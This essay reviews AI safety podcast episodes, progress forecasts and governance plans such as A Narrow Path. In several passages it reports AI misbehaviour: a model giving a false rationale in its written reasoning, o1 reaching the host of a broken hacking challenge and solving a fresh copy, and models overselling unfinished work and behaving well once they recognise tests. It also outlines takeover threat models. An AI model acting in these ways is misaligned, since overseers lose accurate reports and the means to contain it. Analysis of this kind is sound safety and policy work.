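OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons and partly because it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation. That required not training the model on how to behave in that text. Labenz expected the secrecy to make o1 harder to copy, because rivals could not train on its reasoning. He also doubted that written reasoning always reveals why a model gave its answer, and monitoring is much less useful if it often doesn't. In one experiment, researchers showed a model a series of multiple-choice questions whose answer was always A. The model then chose A for the next question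 too, but gave some other reason.

### Labenz's evidence of progress

Labenz's first example was the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The original GPT-4 could handle 8,000 tokens, or about 16 pages. By late 2024, OpenAI's models could handle 128,000, Anthropic's Claude 200,000, and Google's Gemini up to 2 million, 250 times the original GPT-4's limit. Labenz had loaded about 20 research papers into Gemini and asked it questions about all of them together. He warned that early long-context models could accept a lot of text without making good use of it.

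Coding had improved even faster. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. Labenz said the best score was about 50 percent, up from single digits at the start of 2024. Earlier that year, people had been amazed when a product called Devin got 12 percent. But he thought engineers were still reading practically all AI-written code before releasing it.

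Labenz overstated the drop in prices when he said the price of using a model had fallen by "literally a factor of about a thousand" between GPT-3 and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI originally charged $60 per million tokens for its largest GPT-3 model. At its launch in July 2024, GPT-4o mini cost 15 cents per million tokens of input and 60 cents per million of output. The price fell about 400-fold for input and 100-fold for output. But GPT-4o mini was far better than GPT-3, so the price for the same quality fell further, and may well have fallen a thousandfold.

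Labenz combined this figure with a thousandfold rise in OpenAI's revenue and concluded that usage had grown about a millionfold. But his own revenue figures, roughly $20 million a year in early 2022 and $3.7 billion in 2024, show a 185-fold increase. Based on that increase and actual list prices, usage would have grown roughly 20,000 to 75,000 times, or less if many customers paid for more expensive models.

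Labenz was also encouraged by interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic's researchers had found millions of internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. When they strengthened the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge whatever people asked it. Labenz thought most people would not have expected such progress a year earlier. But finding concepts was only the first of three stages, and researchers still had to work out how a model processes them and then how the whole system behaves. He did not know whether they would finish before models became dangerous.

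### A discredited study of AI in science

Labenz thought models were close to expert level on routine tasks but only occasionally made real discoveries. His main evidence that AI was already speeding up science was a new paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT. It reported that scientists at a materials company discovered more new materials and filed more patents after they got an AI tool that proposed candidates. Labenz said the tool made science 20 to 50 percent faster, depending on the measure.

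Six months later, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the paper's data or in "the veracity of the research", and that the author was no longer at MIT. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had thanked, said nobody should rely on its findings. The website that hosted the paper has since removed it, according to The Atlantic. Like Labenz, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress had cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

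Without the paper, the episode has no measurement of AI speeding up a real laboratory's work. The argument about reasoning models is largely unaffected, because the tool in the paper was a specialised materials model, not a language model. Labenz's other example of discovery, a project called Eureka, also stands. GPT-4 wrote scoring rules for training robots, and a simulator quickly showed which worked. Labenz expected progress to be fastest where such automatic checks exist, as in mathematics and coding, and slower in sciences that need physical experiments. It might stall in fields such as poetry, where it is unclear what superhuman work would look like.

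### How the forecasts have fared

AI has improved at mathematics faster than Labenz suggested when he spoke of flashes. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, came out in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

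AI has also solved famous open problems. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. A mathematician disputes the credit. If all the agents ran throughout, that is about 100 years of machine time. Docker's idea of letting a model think until it produced something brilliant was therefore sound, but two hours was far too little for a problem this large. Reasoning training may still mostly draw out existing abilities, as claimed, but the result shows that drawing them out can be enough to produce major new mathematics.

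Labenz was right about the direction of prices. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast about supply also looks accurate so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. If training runs also grow 20 percent longer each year, as they had since 2010, the largest feasible run grows almost fourfold a year, close to the forecast. Investors have also been willing to pay. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was $433 million in all of 2023, but almost $10 billion in just the three months from July to September 2026.

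But progress has depended less on huge training runs than the 2024 report might suggest. Its trend line would have reached about 8 × 10^26 FLOP by August 2026, yet most of that year's Claude models used less than 10^26, according to Kaplan. Better methods evidently produced much of the progress. A shortage of power or chips might therefore slow AI less than the 2024 report implies, although running many agents for long periods also takes a lot of compute.

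The boldest forecast in these episodes was that AGI would arrive around 2027. Labenz said the leaders of the main AI companies all seemed to expect this, and he thought they were sincere, though they had no agreed definition of AGI. He did not know whether superintelligence would follow quickly. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concluded in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal.

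The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects, gives some reason for caution. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index came out in October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Progress was very fast, but the best agent in those results still fell short of a human professional on more than half of the projects. The 2027 forecast looks far more plausible than it did when Labenz repeated it, but AI had not met it by the end of 2026.

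## What did guests think should be done about advanced AI?

SB 1047 would have let companies keep building more capable models if they were careful. Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy wanted the world to stop before building superintelligence. Emilia Javorsky and Tom Barnes discussed problems that careful engineering would not solve, such as concentrated power and unprepared governments. Suzy Shepherd had made a film about the danger of advanced AI.

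Javorsky worked for FLI, and her episode's page invited listeners to apply to an FLI grant programme on her topic. FLI's pages for the other four episodes mention no job or funding from FLI, but Miotti's position was close to that of FLI's leadership. Anthony Aguirre, who led FLI's campaign for SB 1047, argued in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) for closing "the gates" to AGI as well as superintelligence.

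### Javorsky on concentrated power

The worry about power applies even if AI stays under human control. Miotti said in his own episode that whoever controls a technology that can automate large amounts of labour gains enormous economic and military power. A ruler or company that needs fewer workers and soldiers also has less reason to listen to them.

The chapter list for the Future of Life Institute's *Emilia Javorsky on how AI Concentrates Power* shows the topics of her interview but not her answers. The longest chapter, at more than 12 minutes, is on open-source AI. Ten minutes cover the risk of a global monoculture, and eight and a half cover institutions and incentives.

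Open release is only a partial remedy for concentrated power. It lets small firms and poorer countries run a model without anyone's permission, but Miotti pointed out that most "open" models come with their weights (the numbers that training produces) and not with what someone would need to reproduce them, including computing power on Meta's scale. Most users therefore still lack the releasing company's ability to build the next model.

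Open release also gives terrorists and rogue states access to the model. Miotti argued that if dangerous systems spread widely, only far more surveillance could keep people safe, so people who care about liberty should prefer controls on a few large data centres now. But such controls leave the most powerful systems with a handful of companies and governments, which is the outcome Javorsky's episode was about. Society would then have to rely mainly on institutions that share the benefits and constrain the owners, and building those is much harder than releasing a model openly.

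### Barnes on spending, races and resilience

Barnes's episode began with nine minutes on how much the world spends on making AI more capable compared with making it safe. The show notes and chapter list for Future of Life Institute's *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World* (2024) don't give the figures, though the notes link to his Founders Pledge report on advanced AI. The ratio depends heavily on definitions. For example, training a model with human feedback makes it both better behaved and easier to sell, so it could count as either kind of spending. A large gap suggests that safety is neglected, but a donor also needs to know what another million dollars of safety research would achieve.

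The next 19 minutes were about whether the classic story about racing is true. In that story, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. The story assumes that winning is worth having. Suppose a country that races alone gains W if it keeps control of its AI and loses L if it doesn't, and that the chance of losing control is p. Racing then has a positive expected value only if (1 − p)W is greater than pL, which means p must be below W/(W + L). If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, p must be below 10 percent.

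Many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, so two governments with slightly different estimates could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about whether to race. If a rival is already racing, holding back no longer avoids the danger, so joining in becomes more attractive. Each side's decision therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the other, which is a good reason for the US and China to hold talks. More than eight minutes of the episode were about such talks, though without verification they may not change those beliefs much.

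Barnes and Docker then discussed global resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover. Resilience is a backup in case prevention fails. Better defences against pandemics or attacks on power grids would help whether the cause was an AI, a person using one, or neither, and countries can build them without waiting for an agreement. But resilience only helps if people survive the shock, and it does little against a superintelligence actively trying to defeat the defences, the case that worried Miotti and Leahy.

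Governments have since taken up the idea. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's research agenda, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), has a chapter on societal resilience, covering how to monitor the AI ecosystem, respond to incidents and build infrastructure for AI agents.

### Leahy's case that AGI leads to extinction

Leahy discussed The Compendium, a long document about the race to AGI that he and colleagues wrote for non-technical readers. It opens by blaming the arms race on "ideologically motivated groups" that are backed by the big technology companies and compete for government support. Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on Why Humanity Risks Extinction from AGI* (2024) lists nearly 16 minutes on these companies' motives. If ideology drives them, commercial pressure such as fines may not stop them. But motives are hard to establish from outside, and the race could continue without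 ideology because the product makes money.

The longest chapter, at almost 22 minutes, is titled "AI is grown, not written". Programmers write ordinary software line by line. For a language model, they write only a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. Nobody chooses those numbers individually, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do. Miotti made the same point about training with human feedback, which he compared to rewarding an animal you don't understand with candy and hitting it with a stick. This affects what the animal does in front of you, but you learn little about how it will act elsewhere.

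Getting from there to extinction takes several more steps. Companies are trying to build agents that act on their own, and one of these may become far more capable than people. If its aims conflict with ours, it will probably get its way. Leahy described this last step on another podcast, The Great Simplification (2025), by asking who would win if a more intelligent species wanted our resources. He expected that species to win.

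Leahy's argument is weakest on AI's aims. Because AI is grown rather than written, developers cannot be sure what aims a model will have, but it doesn't follow that those aims will be incompatible with human survival. Dogs are also grown rather than written, and most are safe. Leahy could reply that nobody should risk human extinction when the aims are unknown, which is persuasive if the chance of a bad outcome is more than tiny.

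Researchers who expect alignment to be manageable mostly dispute the timing. *The Checklist*, an essay by Sam Bowman of Anthropic, describes a period in which AI is transforming the world but is not yet dramatically superhuman in most areas. People can still loosely follow what it does, and it speeds up safety research along with everything else. Developers would be able to practise on systems that cannot overpower them and use those systems to help with the next ones. Bowman admits that this period could end abruptly if AI-assisted research moves fast enough.

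Evidence from 2026 raises doubts about this view. In *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the race, quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the September 2024 podcast guest. He says current models regularly oversell their work and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. MIRI also cites findings that models can tell when they are being tested and behave well to pass. These findings don't show that models want humanity's resources, but Bowman's approach needs AI to do honest safety research under supervision, and a model that hides sloppy work and recognises tests is poorly suited to that.

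Roughly the last 13 minutes of the interview covered what listeners could do, but FLI's description does not list the actions Leahy recommended.

### Miotti's plan

Miotti agreed with Leahy about the danger and proposed a plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), which he wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. It assumes that superintelligence threatens extinction and describes what would prevent its development for at least 20 years. The plan has three phases.

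| Phase | Goal | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safety | National laws that stop anyone building superintelligence for 20 years |
| 1 | Stability | An international system that rivalry and rogue developers cannot break |
| 2 | Flourishing | A science of intelligence, then powerful AI that stays under human control |

In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Docker asked why the figure was 20 years and not five or fifty. Miotti called the number a "forcing function". He said policymakers with a vague aim can adopt anything that might help a little, whereas with a number they have to check whether the measures together would hold for that long. He also thought governments would need most of the 20 years to build institutions. He expected superintelligence within three to 15 years if nobody intervened.

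Phase 0 relies on licences, limits on compute, and bans on particular kinds of AI. One ban is on AIs improving other AIs, because a system that can upgrade itself will outgrow any other limit. Miotti's team confined this ban to "found systems", which are produced by mathematical optimisation instead of being written by human programmers. Under the ban, GPT-4 could not give considerable help in developing GPT-5, but it could transcribe a meeting at which engineers discussed GPT-5. AI for designing chips would stay legal, and courts would decide the cases in between.

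The definition is broader than Miotti suggested, since nearly every useful modern AI, including ChatGPT, is a found system. He also acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers. The ban would have taken away a tool these companies used every day, and a regulator would have had to inspect their internal work to enforce it.

Another rule covers AIs that can break out of their environment. Miotti had thought this might happen soon, but was surprised to find something like it in OpenAI's report on o1. When a challenge in a hacking exercise turned out to be broken, the model got access to the system hosting the challenge, started a fresh copy and solved that instead. It never left the server, but it crossed a boundary the testers had not meant it to cross. Docker thought companies would want to prevent this anyway. Miotti answered that everyone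 also has an incentive not to go extinct, but companies were still taking that risk.

The plan would also ban "unbounded" AI, whose abilities the developer cannot predict. Engineers make such predictions for bridges when they calculate how many cars one will hold before it is built. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is bounded because it can output only those shapes. A general model could also count as bounded if its developer showed, for example, that its training data had contained no chemistry and that it could not work chemistry out from other material. Few developers of general models could offer such proof for every dangerous ability. Miotti said that people were still discovering new abilities in models a year after release.

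This makes it hard to accept his reassurance to Docker that, even without superintelligence, AI would automate the vast majority of labour at current rates. The plan would treat any AI that outperformed remote workers as if it had crossed a compute threshold, and a model able to do most jobs would presumably be both unbounded and over that threshold. The plan may therefore require giving up much more than he implied, though it could still be worth it if he is right about extinction.

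### Could anyone enforce it?

Phase 1 borrows from nuclear arms control. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would track the world's large computing clusters, make sure countries licensed developers, and let countries check on one another. Miotti considered chips about as easy to control as uranium, because they sit in large buildings that use a lot of power and come from very few suppliers.

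He wanted to cap the computing power of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Capping a data centre's power creates a "breakout time", the time someone breaking the rules would need to train a forbidden model. As an invented example, if a data centre can do at most 10^19 operations per second and a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train, the run would last 10^8 seconds, or about three years. That would give inspectors plenty of time to detect it. But if better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds each year, a run started one year later would take about a year, and one started two years later would take about four months.

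Miotti named algorithmic progress and o1's use of inference compute as reasons not to rely on thresholds alone, and proposed the remote-worker test as a backstop. But that test can only be applied to a model that already exists. Human researchers could keep finding better algorithms through small experiments that inspectors of large data centres wouldn't notice.

Lower limits would leave a larger margin. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a 2023 treaty proposal by Miotti and Akash Wasil set its threshold at 10^21 FLOP and called for a review in Geneva at least once a year. That threshold is about 20,000 times lower than the compute used to train GPT-4, so the rules would have covered many more developers.

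Docker also asked about someone cheating by splitting one run across a hundred sites. Miotti replied that slow connections make this inefficient and that sanctions would deter it. He hoped that chips would eventually report automatically whether a run was licensed. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about a later proposal, describes auditors who could confirm that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were at sites open to American inspection, with American chips open to Chinese inspection on the same terms. This would be a remarkable achievement, but up to 15,000 of every million chips could still be hidden, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

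Enforcement also requires someone to act on what is detected, which is harder than detection. Under the plan, major states would have permanent seats and vetoes on the new body's executive board, as on the UN Security Council. At a November 2024 webinar with Miotti, an audience member objected that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had failed because of a dispute over vetoes. In an answer published in *The Narrow Path* (Wood, 2024), Robert Whitfield, one of the panellists, thought that states would agree much faster if they kept their vetoes, and suggested a quick first treaty followed by a stronger one. That may be realistic, but until the second treaty, the US and China, the countries most able to build a superintelligence, could each block any action against themselves.

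To make joining attractive, the plan includes GUARD, an international laboratory that would do the riskiest research under tight security and share what proved safe with member countries. Docker asked whether a country such as Nigeria could count on getting anything, since a breakthrough in biology can also help someone make a pathogen. Miotti conceded the point and said that some results might go only to governments. This restriction weakens the incentive to join. Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, also concluded that states would need more incentives to sign.

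Others would rely more on threats. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny countries outside the treaty the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence. This could work against a country that imports all its chips, but much less well against one that makes them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed deterrence without a treaty, in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Miotti thought the alternative to cooperation was war, which between nuclear powers meant nuclear war. Sabotage might stop short of that, but spies would have to find the project and the rival would have to choose not to retaliate.

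Miotti cited the atomic energy agency, the bans on human cloning and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that cooperation can work. The convention is a worse precedent than he allowed, because the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Biological weapons and cloning also never promised the economic rewards of AI. Scholefield and her co-authors also describe researchers who expect no binding AI treaty soon, because of great-power rivalry and slow ratification, and who would rather strengthen existing bodies. The plan is fairly convincing on how to find large training runs, but it does not give a leading power enough reason to stay in once it believes it can win.

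### A science to replace the ban

Miotti wanted the prohibition to be temporary. In Phase 2, researchers would learn to measure an AI system's intelligence and to predict it before building the system. Regulators could then find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people, subtract a safety margin and permit everything below the resulting limit. He compared the present to the time before thermometers, when people could only feel the difference between hot and cold water.

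Docker was sceptical, saying that engineers built steam engines before physicists could explain them and made them safer by learning from failures. Miotti replied that a failed superintelligence, unlike a factory explosion, might leave no one alive to learn from it. This is a good argument against relying on trial and error, but it doesn't show that the theory is possible. Intelligence may not have a single scale like temperature, and a model could be dangerously good at persuasion or hacking but poor at other things.

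His first practical step holds up better. He complained that most tests only compare AIs with each other, and wanted governments and economists to give AIs the same tasks as remote workers and see where the AIs failed. The Remote Labor Index now does much of this. He also wanted mathematicians to work on formal proofs that software will behave as specified, starting with a system's most important parts. Developers had already written such proofs for some military helicopter software.

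### Shepherd's film

These proposals need voters and politicians who take superintelligence seriously, but most people do not read policy plans. Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* follows a team of television writers who have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next season. The setting lets the characters raise and debate the usual objections without robots or explosions.

Judging by its chapters, *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and "Writing Doom"* (Future of Life Institute, 2024) was mainly about craft. Humour, concise writing and feedback each got five to nine minutes, AI in filmmaking got three, and the search for meaning in an automated world got the last 13. It is unclear from FLI's description whether the film "Writing Doom" was connected to FLI's own film contest. A good script can make a danger vivid even if the danger isn't real, so a film's vividness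 is not evidence for the danger it shows.

### The campaign for a ban since 2024

In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed. The statement has no fixed term like Miotti's 20 years and leaves open who would enforce the ban and how, which probably made it easier to sign.

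Miotti returned to the podcast in February 2026. The description of Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence* shows that his emphasis had moved from designing institutions to winning support. He and Docker compared AI lobbying with the tobacco industry's and spent eight minutes on political awareness, and the page links to tools for contacting lawmakers. The episode still covered race dynamics and controls on self-improving AI. By that month, his organisation had briefed more than 150 lawmakers and won the support of over 100 British parliamentarians, according to Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI*. Such support puts pressure on a government but does not commit it to anything, and no international ban was in force by December 2026.

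Some people who share Miotti's fears want to delay superintelligence, not prohibit it. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors called for slowing the race so that superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, as reported in Axios' *First look* (2026). Delay is easier to win support for than prohibition, and it would still give society time to prepare. But it needs much the same inspections, and each side would still have to trust that the other had slowed down.

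The leading companies proposed regulation instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework from OpenAI and notes that eight days later Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the US aviation regulator. The institute found that OpenAI had worked out how federal law would override state laws in far more detail than how to measure what a model can do. Miotti had asked governments in 2024 to start developing ways to measure this.
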